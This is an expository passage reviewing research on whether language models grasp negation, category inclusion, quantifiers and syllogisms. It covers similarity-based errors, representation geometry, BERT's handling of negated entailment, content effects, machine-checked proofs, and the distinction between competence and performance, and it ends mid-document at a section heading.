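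The researchers asked four open models questions with an invented word, like "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Half of the 4,032 category pairs combined a wider category with one of its members, and the other half combined a wider category with a non-member. Half of the non-members were as similar as possible to the wider category, and the other half were as dissimilar as possible.

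One of their two measures of similarity came from experiments in which people saw three things and picked the odd one out. On this measure, where 1 is the maximum, penguins score 0.82 for similarity to birds, gazelles 0.87 and bees 0.92. A system that relied only on this score could not accept penguins as birds without also accepting gazelles and bees.

| Model | Correct answers | Correlation with similarity | Swap works, all kinds of pair | Swap works, hard pairs |
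|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 0.59 | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 0.62 | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0.68 | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 0.65 | 85% | 67% |

Similarity alone could account for most of the models' 79–85% scores on inclusion. A system that accepted every member and every similar outsider, and rejected only the dissimilar outsiders, would be right about all the members and half of the outsiders, which is 75% of the pairs. The fairest comparison is therefore between members and similar outsiders. On average, every model except Llama favoured "yes" for members, including atypical ones, and "no" for similar outsiders. Llama leaned towards "yes" for both. So most of the models distinguished members from outsiders even where similarity alone would have given the wrong answer.

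Similarity still mattered, since the models were more likely to answer "yes" for typical members than for atypical ones. The correlations in the table exaggerate this effect. Members tend to be more similar to a category than non-members are, and the design made half of the non-members very dissimilar, so even a system that used only membership would show some correlation.

The second measure of similarity was based on the contexts in which words occur. It places headlights close to vehicles, at 0.82, although a headlight is a part of a vehicle, not a kind of vehicle. The models did slightly better with outsiders chosen by this measure, at 84–90%. They may separate inclusion more easily from association, or from the relation of part to whole, than from similarity as people judge it.

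Rodriguez and colleagues also looked for where the network holds the judgement "B is a kind of A". A single number in the internal state may not mean anything on its own, so they trained a method that rewrites the state in new coordinates and finds a portion of them that carries the judgement. They then swapped that portion between prompts. If a prompt about birds and orchids receives it from a prompt about birds and robins, the answer should change from "no" to "yes". The swap worked best at the end of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma. The method did worse in a control where it had to produce the arbitrary words *chart* and *view* instead of "yes" and "no", so it was not simply memorising its training examples.

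The last column of the table shows how the same swap performed on only the hard pairs, which are the untypical members and similar outsiders. Performance dropped by 17 or 18 points, but by only 3 to 5 with the measure based on word contexts. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are entangled in the part of the state that controls the answer.

That conclusion may be right, but the drop could have another cause. The experiment scored each swap against the true categories. If a model had already misclassified bees as birds by the point where the swap was made, swapping in that state would carry over the mistake and count as a failure, even if the later layers represented membership cleanly.

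Entanglement also wouldn't show that a model lacks the concept, unless people lack it too. The questions said "birds are daxable", which, unlike "all birds are daxable", allows exceptions, so a sensible person might think penguins could be one. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that in people, membership might determine whether a property carries over, and similarity how confident they are that it does. Sloman never asked about non-members such as bats, so his results can't confirm this.

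None of the questions ran in the other direction, from robins to birds. A system that accepted a pair whenever either category included the other would have done just as well, so the experiment provides evidence about similarity but doesn't test whether models treat inclusion as one-way.

### When similarity is the right guide

Inferring that birds or sparrows have a property because robins do is property induction. The conclusion isn't certain, and similarity is a reasonable guide to how likely it is. What counts as similar depends on the property. In an example that Rodriguez and colleagues take from earlier research, people expect bears and whales to share an anatomical feature because both are mammals, but might expect tigers and eagles to share a way of studying their prey before attacking.

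Han and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on tasks of this kind. GPT-3.5 missed many features of the human judgements. GPT-4 reproduced most of them, but notably missed that an extra example can make people less confident. For instance, people told that crows and peacocks have some property may think that all birds have it, but they become less sure that it has anything to do with birds when told that rabbits have it too.

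Matching people on property induction is therefore not by itself evidence that a system has the concept of inclusion, because a system that only judged similarity well could match many of their answers. Someone with the concept would be certain that robins have whatever all birds have, but would only guess that birds have what robins have.

### Categories as directions

Inclusion might show up more clearly in how a model arranges its categories internally. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) worked out how categories should be arranged if they are directions in the space of a model's internal states.

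They start from the last step of the computation. The network turns the text x into a list of numbers, λ(x), and has a fixed list of numbers γ(y) for each token y. The token's probability depends on how well the two lists match:

P(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here · is the dot product, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. The odds between two tokens then depend only on the difference between their lists:

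ln [P(cat | x) / P(dog | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(cat) − γ(dog))

Suppose the direction ℓ_animal represents ANIMAL. Adding it to λ(x) should make animal words more probable without favouring *cat* over *dog*, because a direction that favoured *cat* would represent a mixture of ANIMAL and CAT. By the formula, adding ℓ_animal changes the log odds of *cat* over *dog* by ℓ_animal · (γ(cat) − γ(dog)), which is zero only if the two words have the same dot product with ℓ_animal. In an ideal representation, every animal word therefore has the same positive dot product with ℓ_animal, and every other word has a dot product of zero.

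Inclusion meets this condition, but similarity doesn't. By the same argument, *penguin* must match ℓ_bird exactly as well as *robin* does.

In an invented example of how the levels of a hierarchy relate, ℓ_animal is (1, 0, 0), ℓ_bird is (1, 1, 0) and ℓ_mammal is (1, 0, 1).

| Word | Its numbers | Match with ANIMAL | Match with BIRD | Match with MAMMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
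| dog | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| ant | (1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BIRD consists of ANIMAL plus something extra, (0, 1, 0), which separates birds from other animals. The extra part is at right angles to ANIMAL, meaning that their dot product is zero. Park and colleagues prove that this must hold whenever one category includes another and both have ideal representations:

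ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0

They also prove that ANIMAL is at right angles to the difference between BIRD and MAMMAL, so a push towards ANIMAL favours neither BIRD nor MAMMAL. A set of alternatives forms the corners of a shape, such as a triangle for mammal, bird and fish.

To test the theory, the researchers looked for a direction in Gemma 2B for each of 593 noun categories from WordNet. They first rescaled the tokens' lists of numbers so that they varied equally in all directions. They then estimated each direction from 70% of a category's words and tested it on the other 30%. The held-out words matched the direction about as well as the theory requires, while random words hardly matched it. When the researchers shuffled the lists among the tokens, the held-out words no longer matched. They also found the right angles between levels, and results for Llama 3 8B were similar.

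They also added the direction that leads from PLANT to ANIMAL. The log odds of an animal word against a plant word rose by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log odds between mammal and reptile words changed by only −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.2. Adding the direction therefore separated the two levels on average, but for individual pairs of mammal and reptile words it often changed the odds by a factor of about three one way or the other.

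### Whether the right angles mean anything

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same geometry appears almost everywhere. They found right angles among words for emotions, including between joy and sadness, which they would expect to point in opposite directions. They also found right angles among nonsense categories filled with random objects, and even after replacing Gemma's lists of numbers with random ones.

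Part of the reason is the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, and a cosine of 0 means a right angle. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions, so the typical cosine is about 0.02, which is nearly a right angle. The rescaling also pushes the tokens' lists towards right angles with one another.

The other part is that nested word lists produce the pattern by themselves. Take three tokens a, b and c whose lists are at right angles and have length 1. Make up a category BLEGG that contains all three, and a narrower category LANT that contains only a. With the scaling that the theory requires, the direction for BLEGG is the average, (a + b + c)/3, and the direction for LANT is a. Then

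ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The right angle is there although the categories mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum instead of the average, which gives −2, but their point survives the correction.)

Park and colleagues had noticed this problem. When they used all the words, their shuffled version of Gemma showed the same right angles as the real one. They therefore drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that the sample for BIRD was no longer entirely within the sample for ANIMAL. The right angles remained in the real model but disappeared in the shuffled one, where the cosine was around −0.2, much further from zero than chance alone would produce in so many dimensions. The right angles also disappeared when they replaced a category's parent with a randomly chosen category.

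The critique undermines the pictures of right angles and triangles more than it undermines the comparison between the real and shuffled models. But that comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the theory suggests. The real model differs from the shuffled one because words in the same category have something in common, so different samples of bird words point in much the same direction. That would also be true of a model that only grouped similar words together.

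*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) strengthens this doubt. It derives a hierarchical arrangement from how often words appear near one another, and finds it in word2vec, a 2013 method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. The directions in which these numbers vary most separate the broad branches of WordNet, and later directions separate the finer ones. The paper finds the same arrangement in language models and argues that it need not come from exact right angles between concepts. Association, a relation close to inclusion, can therefore produce an arrangement that looks like a hierarchy. A model with such an arrangement might still have the concept of inclusion, since it could use the arrangement to work out which categories include which.

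*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers another proposal, in which inclusion follows from geometry. It treats each attribute as a direction with a threshold, and a concept as the region where the model's internal state passes the thresholds for certain attributes. If BIRD requires feathers and a beak, and ROBIN requires those and a red breast, then any state in the ROBIN region is also in the BIRD region. A state in the BIRD region need not be in the ROBIN region, and if the BIRD region lies within the ANIMAL region, so does the ROBIN region. An untypical member of a concept is as fully inside its region as a typical one.

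### From arrangement to use

A model could have any of these arrangements and never use it to draw an inference. Park and colleagues' intervention doesn't test for such use, because it takes place after the network has finished processing the text. The change in the odds between two words follows from the formula for the last step and is the same for every text, so a prompt about what robins inherit from birds would have produced the same change. The intervention shows that the direction for ANIMAL makes the model more likely to produce an animal word, but the same could be true of a system with only a habit of word use.

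The method also covers only the final layer and only categories that the model can name with a single token. Rodriguez and colleagues found the judgement about membership much earlier, in the middle layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to the middle layers and to longer names, with examples such as Babe Ruth and baseball players. Strictly, this is an example of membership rather than inclusion, because Babe Ruth is an individual and not a category.

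An experiment could combine these approaches to test how a model uses a direction. A researcher would find the direction for BIRD in the middle layers, add it to the internal state for *bats*, and ask the model two questions: "If all birds are daxable, are all bats daxable?" and "If all bats are daxable, are all birds daxable?" If the model uses the direction to represent inclusion, only its answer to the first question should change. If "yes" became more likely for both, the intervention would only have made bats seem more like birds.

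## Negation and inclusion combined: quantifiers, syllogisms and proofs

A model might handle *not* and inclusion separately but still go wrong when a sentence needs both, because negation reverses the direction of entailment. "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog", since all poodles are dogs. When both sentences are negated, "Rex is not a dog" entails "Rex is not a poodle", since he would be a dog if he were a poodle.

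| Step | Follows? | Judging by similarity | Ignoring *not* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rex is a poodle, so Rex is a dog | yes | accepts | accepts |
| Rex is a dog, so Rex is a poodle | no | accepts (wrong) | rejects |
| Rex is not a dog, so Rex is not a poodle | yes | accepts | rejects (wrong) |
| Rex is not a poodle, so Rex is not a dog | no | accepts (wrong) | accepts (wrong) |

Poodles are as similar to dogs as dogs are to poodles, so a reasoner that relies on similarity gives the same answer when the two categories are swapped. It scores 50% however it interprets *not*. A reasoner that understands inclusion but ignores *not* also scores 50%, because it gets every plain step right and every negated step wrong. Scoring the plain and negated steps separately distinguishes the two reasoners.

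*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tested whether models encode the direction of inclusion. If they do, a probe that recognises *dog* as narrower and *animal* as wider should switch its answer when the words change places. The probes instead favoured the hypernym, the wider word. A model could also get the plain steps right by using a shortcut. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that, in two collections of inference examples, the wider word was usually in the second sentence when the inference was valid and in the first when it wasn't. A model could learn to look for the wider word in the second sentence, which would give the wrong answer to both negated steps.

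### BERT and the reversal

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, built 2,678 items of this kind, 1,202 of them with *not*. They took sentences from a standard collection and replaced one noun with a hypernym or hyponym. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the second sentence does not entail the first. Each pair appears in both orders, so guessing would score 50%.

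A BERT model trained on the standard collection scored 94.4% on the plain items and 2.2% on the negated ones, almost exactly as it would if it ignored *not*. Only 38 of the collection's examples had negation in both sentences, so the model had little chance to learn its effect. Adding another collection with about 18,000 such examples to the training data barely changed the result, though perhaps few of them depended on negation reversing the direction of inference.

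Geiger and colleagues then trained BERT on some of the negated items and tested it on others, with nouns that had not appeared in that training. It scored 90.0%. A copy that had not been trained on the standard collection scored 96.7%, but a copy that had never been trained to predict text scored 62.3%. Text prediction had apparently taught BERT which nouns include which, and the extra training had taught it to reverse the relation.

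The general method would be to work out which noun includes the other, then reverse the result if *not* is present. If BERT works this way, some part of its internal state must hold the relation between the nouns before the reversal. Copying that part from a sentence pair about pugs and dogs into a negated pair about trees and elms should then change the answer from "follows" to "doesn't follow".

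Geiger and colleagues made about 7 million such swaps at one place in the network. They found four groups of items within which every swap had the predicted effect, the largest with 98 items. Swaps with random effects would almost never produce a group larger than 20, so BERT used something like the method on those items. But the largest group makes up less than 4% of the collection and covers only 13 of the collection's 69 narrower nouns, as one would expect from a rule for one family of nouns. Larger groups may exist, because the search was quick and covered only one location thoroughly.

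Researchers have since intervened on newer models without training them for the task. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave models an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and asked whether a claim must be true, must be false or could be either. They proposed that a model computes

r = m × p_assumption × p_claim

Here m is 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 if they don't. Each p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A result of 1 means the claim is true, −1 means it is false, and 0 means it is undetermined. Two negated sentences about the same visit give (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the claim is true.

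In Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, researchers located a part of the internal state that seemed to hold the product of the two *p*s. Replacing it with its opposite reversed the answer more than 99% of the time. They had located it using only *did not*, but the replacement worked just as well for *never*, *it is not the case that* and *failed to*, which would not be expected if the models had a separate rule for each form of negation.

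However, when the two sentences describe the same event, the product is 1 exactly when the answer is "true". The swap may therefore have replaced the model's verdict rather than its comparison of the two sentences, as Doan and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula also doesn't cover inclusion, since two sentences that differ only in *poodle* and *dog* would count as describing different events. It returns "undetermined" even for "No one visited PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA", which contradict each other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that *not* has a common effect across wordings, but it doesn't test inclusion.

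### *All*, *some* and *no*

Sentences with *all*, *some* and *no* also combine negation with inclusion. Each can be rewritten with only *there is* and *not*:

| Statement | Rewritten | *Dogs* can become | *Bark* can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some dogs bark | There is a dog that barks | animals | make a noise |
| No dogs bark | There is not a dog that barks | poodles | bark loudly |
| All dogs bark | There is not a dog that does not bark | poodles | make a noise |
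| Some dogs do not bark | There is a dog that does not bark | animals | bark loudly |

The last two columns give replacements that keep the statement true. A word with no *not* in front of it can be replaced by a wider category, a word with one *not* by a narrower category, and a word with two by a wider category again. The rewritten version of "All dogs bark" has one *not* before *dog* and two before *bark*, so "All poodles bark" and "All dogs make a noise" both follow. Someone with the concepts of negation and inclusion could work out all eight entries without learning any of them separately.

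A syllogism draws a conclusion from two statements of these kinds that share a category. For example, if all bakers are artists and some bakers are chemists, then some artists are chemists. Of the 64 possible pairs of premises, 37 support no conclusion about how the other two categories are related.

*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM 2 models, trained only to predict text, on all 64 premise pairs and compared their answers with those of 139 people. The premises used 30 sets of unrelated categories, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. On the 27 pairs that have a valid conclusion, the best model was right about 75% of the time and people about 50%.

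On the other 37 pairs, the models almost never answered "nothing follows". A model that scored 75% on the pairs that have a conclusion and 0% on the rest would score about 32% overall. People also avoid answering "nothing follows", but much less strongly. The prompt partly explains the models' avoidance, since Eisape and colleagues found another way of asking that could get them to give this answer. Even so, someone who has the concept ALL must be able to recognise when a conclusion doesn't follow.

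People and models of every size shared one error. From "No artists are bakers" and "All bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists. The correct conclusion, that some chemists are not artists, came up only 3% of the time. The popular answer would follow if "All bakers are chemists" also meant that all chemists are bakers. People and models may be treating inclusion as symmetric, although the scores alone can't establish that.

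By late 2025, simple syllogisms had become easy for the best models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that six models scored above 95% at judging whether a syllogism is valid, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6%.

### Believable conclusions

The categories in Eisape and colleagues' study were unrelated, so common knowledge couldn't help or hinder reasoning as it can in ordinary arguments. Given that all students read and some readers write essays, many people accept that some students write essays. If the second premise is instead that some readers are professors, far fewer accept that some students are professors. Neither conclusion follows, because the readers who write essays or are professors may not include any students.

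Psychologists call this influence of subject matter a content effect. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, found it in people and in models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, regardless of the argument's logical form. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of most models and people depended more on the logic. On very simple inferences, such as from "puddles are bigger than seas" to "seas are smaller than puddles", content made little difference to accuracy.

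Lampinen and colleagues' hardest task was Wason's card problem, which depends on the same reversal as Rex and the dogs. The rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The D card needs checking, and so does the 7 card, because a card without a 3 must not have a D. The 3 card doesn't, because a 3 can have any letter behind it. Most people pick D and 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The models generally did better than people on this task, and a realistic rule helped them even more than it helped people.

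Recent work gives a mixed picture. A 2026 competition used 960 syllogisms, with valid and invalid arguments evenly divided between believable and unbelievable ones. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring formula, where CE is the size of the content effect:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real categories. It reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15, which gives a score of only 44.86. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100 by having a language model help extract each argument's form and then looking the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. This shows that the form of such arguments can be extracted reliably, but validity was determined by the table lookup.

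Writing out the reasoning doesn't always remove the effect of believability. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that reasoned step by step and still rejected arguments on the grounds that birds obviously aren't cows. But in the 2025 study, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts matched the believability of the conclusion about half the time, as expected if it was judging validity alone. The smallest Llama models' verdicts matched believability more closely than validity.

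Logical reasoning and belief may be partly separate inside the network. *FregeLogic* cites a 2025 study that traced a three-stage process for syllogisms and found additional attention heads that feed beliefs into that process. If so, a model could have a sound way of using *all* and still give a wrong answer because of those heads.

### "Implausible" and invented sports

Another way to keep models from relying on common knowledge is to invent the subject matter. In *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) told models that Judy Tate plays turboglide and that a certain action happens in turboglide. They then asked whether a sentence saying that she did it was plausible. Some versions asked whether it was *implausible*, which reverses the correct answer. The models saw three worked examples first.

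| Model | Real names | Invented names | *Implausible* in examples and question | *Implausible* in question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.0% | 56.7% | 92.3% | 66.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.7% | 59.8% | 72.8% | 36.6% |
| LLaMA 65B | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.7% | 22.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 99.8% | 84.9% | 99.0% | 4.9% |

LLaMA 30B scores 99.0% on questions that use *implausible* when the examples before them also use *implausible*, but 4.9% when the examples use *plausible*. In the first case, a model can answer correctly by copying the pattern "same sport, so no" without knowing what the prefix does. In the second, copying gives "same sport, so yes", which is wrong. The 99.0% is therefore poor evidence that the model understands negation, and the 4.9% fits a model that copies the examples and ignores *im-*.

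GPT-4 scored low with invented names for a different reason. It answered "no" about 94% of the time, perhaps because names such as "turboglide" were not in its training data. These models are old, and prefixes no longer seem to be the main difficulty. Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models, which did better with *incorrect* than with *not correct*.

### Translating, refuting and judging

A model that judges an argument correctly may not be able to say what would make it invalid. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) therefore tests three abilities separately. In the symbolisation task, the model translates a sentence into logical notation. In the validity task, it picks which of six conclusions follow from some premises. In the countermodel task, it describes a small imaginary world where the premises of an invalid argument are true and its conclusion is false.

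One of their examples has the form "All F are G; a is G; so a is F", as in "All poodles are dogs; Rex is a dog; so Rex is a poodle". A countermodel needs only two objects, 0 and 1. Both are dogs, only 0 is a poodle, and Rex is 1, so the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

| Model | Validity | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 13.0% |
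| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 89.0% |

Qwen3-32B also scored 85.0% on symbolisation. The nine models averaged 81.1% on validity in English and 82.8% in a language with invented words such as *tove* and *borogove*, so they weren't relying on familiar facts.

Rabern and colleagues conclude that language models approximate good reasoning without the procedures logicians use. The countermodel scores support this for most of the models they tested. Nearly three quarters of the faulty countermodels were in the right format but failed to refute the argument, usually because they made a premise false. Training a small model on translation and countermodels improved both skills but not its judgements of validity, which suggests that it had been judging validity by some other means.

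But Qwen3-32B did well at everything, and its written reasoning was about 7.5 times as long as the other models'. The others may have had the concepts but needed longer reasoning to apply them. The experiment used models available in July and August 2025, before much longer reasoning became routine. The inferential criterion also doesn't obviously require countermodels. Many people reason well with *all* but couldn't describe a two-object world in set notation.

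GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a smaller gap of the same kind. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026) reports that GPT-5 judged 255 of 256 syllogistic problems correctly when they used ordinary words, and all of them when they used long random symbols. But its explanation was wrong for 16 of the 255, and for roughly 10% of the problems with random symbols. The task included drawing the categories as circles, with inclusion shown as one circle inside another.

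The scope of *not* in English can be ambiguous, which complicates translation. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes 42 cases where a checking system accepted "not every A is B" as a translation of "As are not B", although the benchmark meant "no A is B". Grammar allows both readings, and only ordinary usage favours "no A is B". Some apparent reasoning errors may therefore be choices between readings. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that when formal validity conflicted with everyday interpretation, models trained to reason at length tended to favour formal validity, while other models tended to favour the everyday answer.

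### Proofs that a machine can check

Longer proofs require a model to apply *not* and *all* many times in a row. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts and rules, rewarding them for finding the one statement among several that could be proved. The researchers made the other statements unprovable by removing a fact or changing an "is" to "is not", so a model that ignored *not* would sometimes find more than one proof.

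The training needed to reach 90% accuracy grew in proportion to D^γ, where D is the depth of the proof. For rules with only "if–then", γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training. With *and*, *not*, *or* and *all* added, γ was 2.60, so doubling the depth required about six times as much training. The models could still learn these combinations, and Wang and colleagues conclude that failures on long proofs don't come from a fundamental limit of the network's design.

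The most advanced AI systems now work on research mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks that every step follows by a permitted rule. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

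Lean treats "not p" as the claim that p leads to a contradiction, and "for all x" as a claim that one can apply to any particular thing. Given that all poodles are dogs and that Rex is not a dog, a proof that Rex is not a poodle goes like this:

1. Suppose that Rex is a poodle.
2. Apply the statement about all poodles to Rex. He is a dog.
3. This contradicts the premise that he is not a dog.
4. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so Rex is not a poodle.

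The checker would reject the inference from "Rex is not a poodle" to "Rex is not a dog", because being a dog does not imply being a poodle.

On the inferential criterion, proofs like these are the best behavioural evidence so far. The steps depend only on form, the subjects are unfamiliar, and a model that confused *not* with the opposite, or inclusion with similarity, would soon produce a step that the checker rejects. Peacocke would still ask whether the model took each step because of its form, which the finished proof can't show.

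Published proofs are also a selection, because the checker discards failed attempts and keeps only flawless proofs. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It completes a 100-step proof without error with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so it needs about 170 attempts on average. Blind guessing would never produce such a proof, but a system that misapplies *not* fairly often could. The share of attempts that fail, and the kinds of step that fail, would be better evidence than the number of theorems proved.

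Formal proof gives less evidence that a model meets the other criteria. Conventional theorem provers, such as the program that checked the answers in LogicSkills, have long manipulated *not* and *all* correctly, and hardly anyone credits them with concepts. They can't tell whether "The soup is not hot" is true of a bowl of soup described in English, so they fail the sorting criterion outside their own notation. Proof does show recombination, since the same symbols for *not* and *all* work with every predicate in the language. It shows self-correction only if the model, rather than the checker, finds the mistakes. Harnad would add that a proof connects symbols only with other symbols.

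A model could therefore prove theorems and still answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. An English question may leave unclear what *not* applies to, or invite a different reading, whereas Lean's notation fixes this. "The capital of Spain" is also strongly associated with one answer, unlike a statement about unfamiliar mathematical objects, and content effects suggest that such associations can lead a model to an illogical answer. Finally, a model can work on a proof at length and discard failed attempts, but a user sees its first answer to a simple question.

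It's possible to have the concept NOT and apply it unreliably to the English word. Mathematicians can be unreliable in a similar way. Lampinen and colleagues cite research in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the card problem with letters and numbers, although choosing the 7 requires only the inference from "not a dog" to "not a poodle".

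## Whether errors show that a concept is missing

Mathematicians who choose the wrong cards in a card puzzle have the concept NOT, because they use it correctly in their work every day. Their error looks like a lapse. Language models also use *not* correctly much of the time, so some of their errors may be lapses too.

### Competence and performance

The idea of a lapse relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of native speakers who say "I swimmed yesterday" or lose track of "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". They know the grammar but run short of attention or memory. People who speak only English, by contrast, can't follow Mandarin because they never learned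 it.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence without mentioning knowledge, as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence:

- **Extra demands.** Models that solved letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting letters, which models do badly.
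- **Too little computation.** An experimental model had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds of internal processing it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", which was right.
- **Interference.** A small network trained on a kind of addition had learned a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept getting in the way until later training removed them.

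Without limits, the distinction between competence and performance can be used to defend any hypothesis against contrary evidence. Someone who believes a model has a concept can explain any failure by claiming that something blocked the concept, while a sceptic can attribute any success to a shortcut. Defining competence as performance under "ideal conditions" makes this worse, because if those conditions include further training, a model already counts as competent at everything it could ever learn.

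Research on chimpanzees suggests a limit to how far failures can be blamed on obstacles rather than missing competence. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but the cause might be their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax, and Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence. Anyone who wanted to blame another obstacle, such as Nim's motivation, would have to remove that too and test again.

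The remedy also must not supply the answer, as worked examples do when a model can simply copy them.

### Three readings of an error

An error with *not* or *all* can mean that the model lacks the concept, that it has the concept but something overrides it, or that it is using a different concept, such as oppositeness instead of negation. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| If the tester … | Concept absent | Present but overridden | Different concept in use |
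|---|---|---|---|
| uses new words | scores fall towards guessing | errors become rarer, because no familiar answer competes | the same kind of case goes wrong |
| adds an instruction, or examples on other subjects | little change, unless the model can copy the answer | large improvement | little change, unless the instruction explains the difference |
| allows more time to reason | answers vary but don't improve | improvement | the same wrong answers, perhaps more consistently |
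| intervenes inside the model | no single change corrects answers on many subjects | weakening the competing process corrects them | one change works on many subjects but gives the neighbour's answers |

No single row is decisive. Unfamiliar text alone can lower scores, as Pasternak found with random symbols. Extra time may let a model write out the definition of *not* and apply it line by line. Peacocke would not count this as having the concept, because he requires the inferences to be compelling without being derived.

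An unfamiliar mechanism also doesn't show that a model has a different concept. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that adds by an unfamiliar but general method with one that looks up memorised sums. Only the first is competent at addition, whether or not people add that way. Likewise, a network that reaches "not Madrid" by suppressing one city could have the ordinary concept NOT if its answers are right across the full range of cases.

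*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) proposes a standard for the last row of the table. Competent performance depends causally on the properties that matter to the task and stays the same when other properties change. The answer should therefore change after an intervention on negation but not after one on the city's fame.

### The Madrid error

For the models that Yoon and colleagues tested, a missing concept of negation is the hardest explanation of the errors to defend. The models often changed their answers in response to *not*, so the word had some effect on them. In Gemma, it also had a similar internal effect across many subjects.

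The obvious alternative concept, "another thing of the same kind", doesn't explain the error either, because a model that used it would answer "Paris" and be marked right.

The interventions partly support the view that something overrides negation. Disabling the late layers that promote the affirmative answer corrected some of the errors that Zhou and colleagues found, and strengthening the effect of *not* stopped many of Gemma's repetitions. The models also repeated confident answers more often, so their performance depended on confidence, which should have made no difference.

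It is less clear that the overridden ability is a sound grasp of negation. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a system can fail at a task and still be competent if its failures come from different parts of the system than its successes. The late layers in Zhou and colleagues' study fit that description. In Gemma, however, most of the correction came from strengthening the same neurons that help it succeed. That looks more like a weak ability than a full one blocked by something else.

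Invented names could help to show whether an error comes from a missing concept. Suppose a passage states that Blen is the capital of Dorvia and that Tarp is another Dorvian city, then asks what is not the capital of Dorvia. If the Madrid error comes from Madrid's long association with Spain, models should do better on the Dorvia question. They might do worse, though, because the passage has just mentioned Blen, and the older models that Truong and colleagues tested tended to copy from the previous sentence.

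The model may also have taken the question for a slip of the tongue. If so, the error should almost disappear with the prompt "Name a city that is not the capital of Spain", which asks for the same thing but can't easily be a slip. For a base model, "Madrid" might even be a good answer to the original question. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that a model trained to continue human text can be treated as a model of human performance. If people usually answer the question they think the speaker meant, a base model that does so is predicting them correctly.

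### Defining a concept without being able to use it

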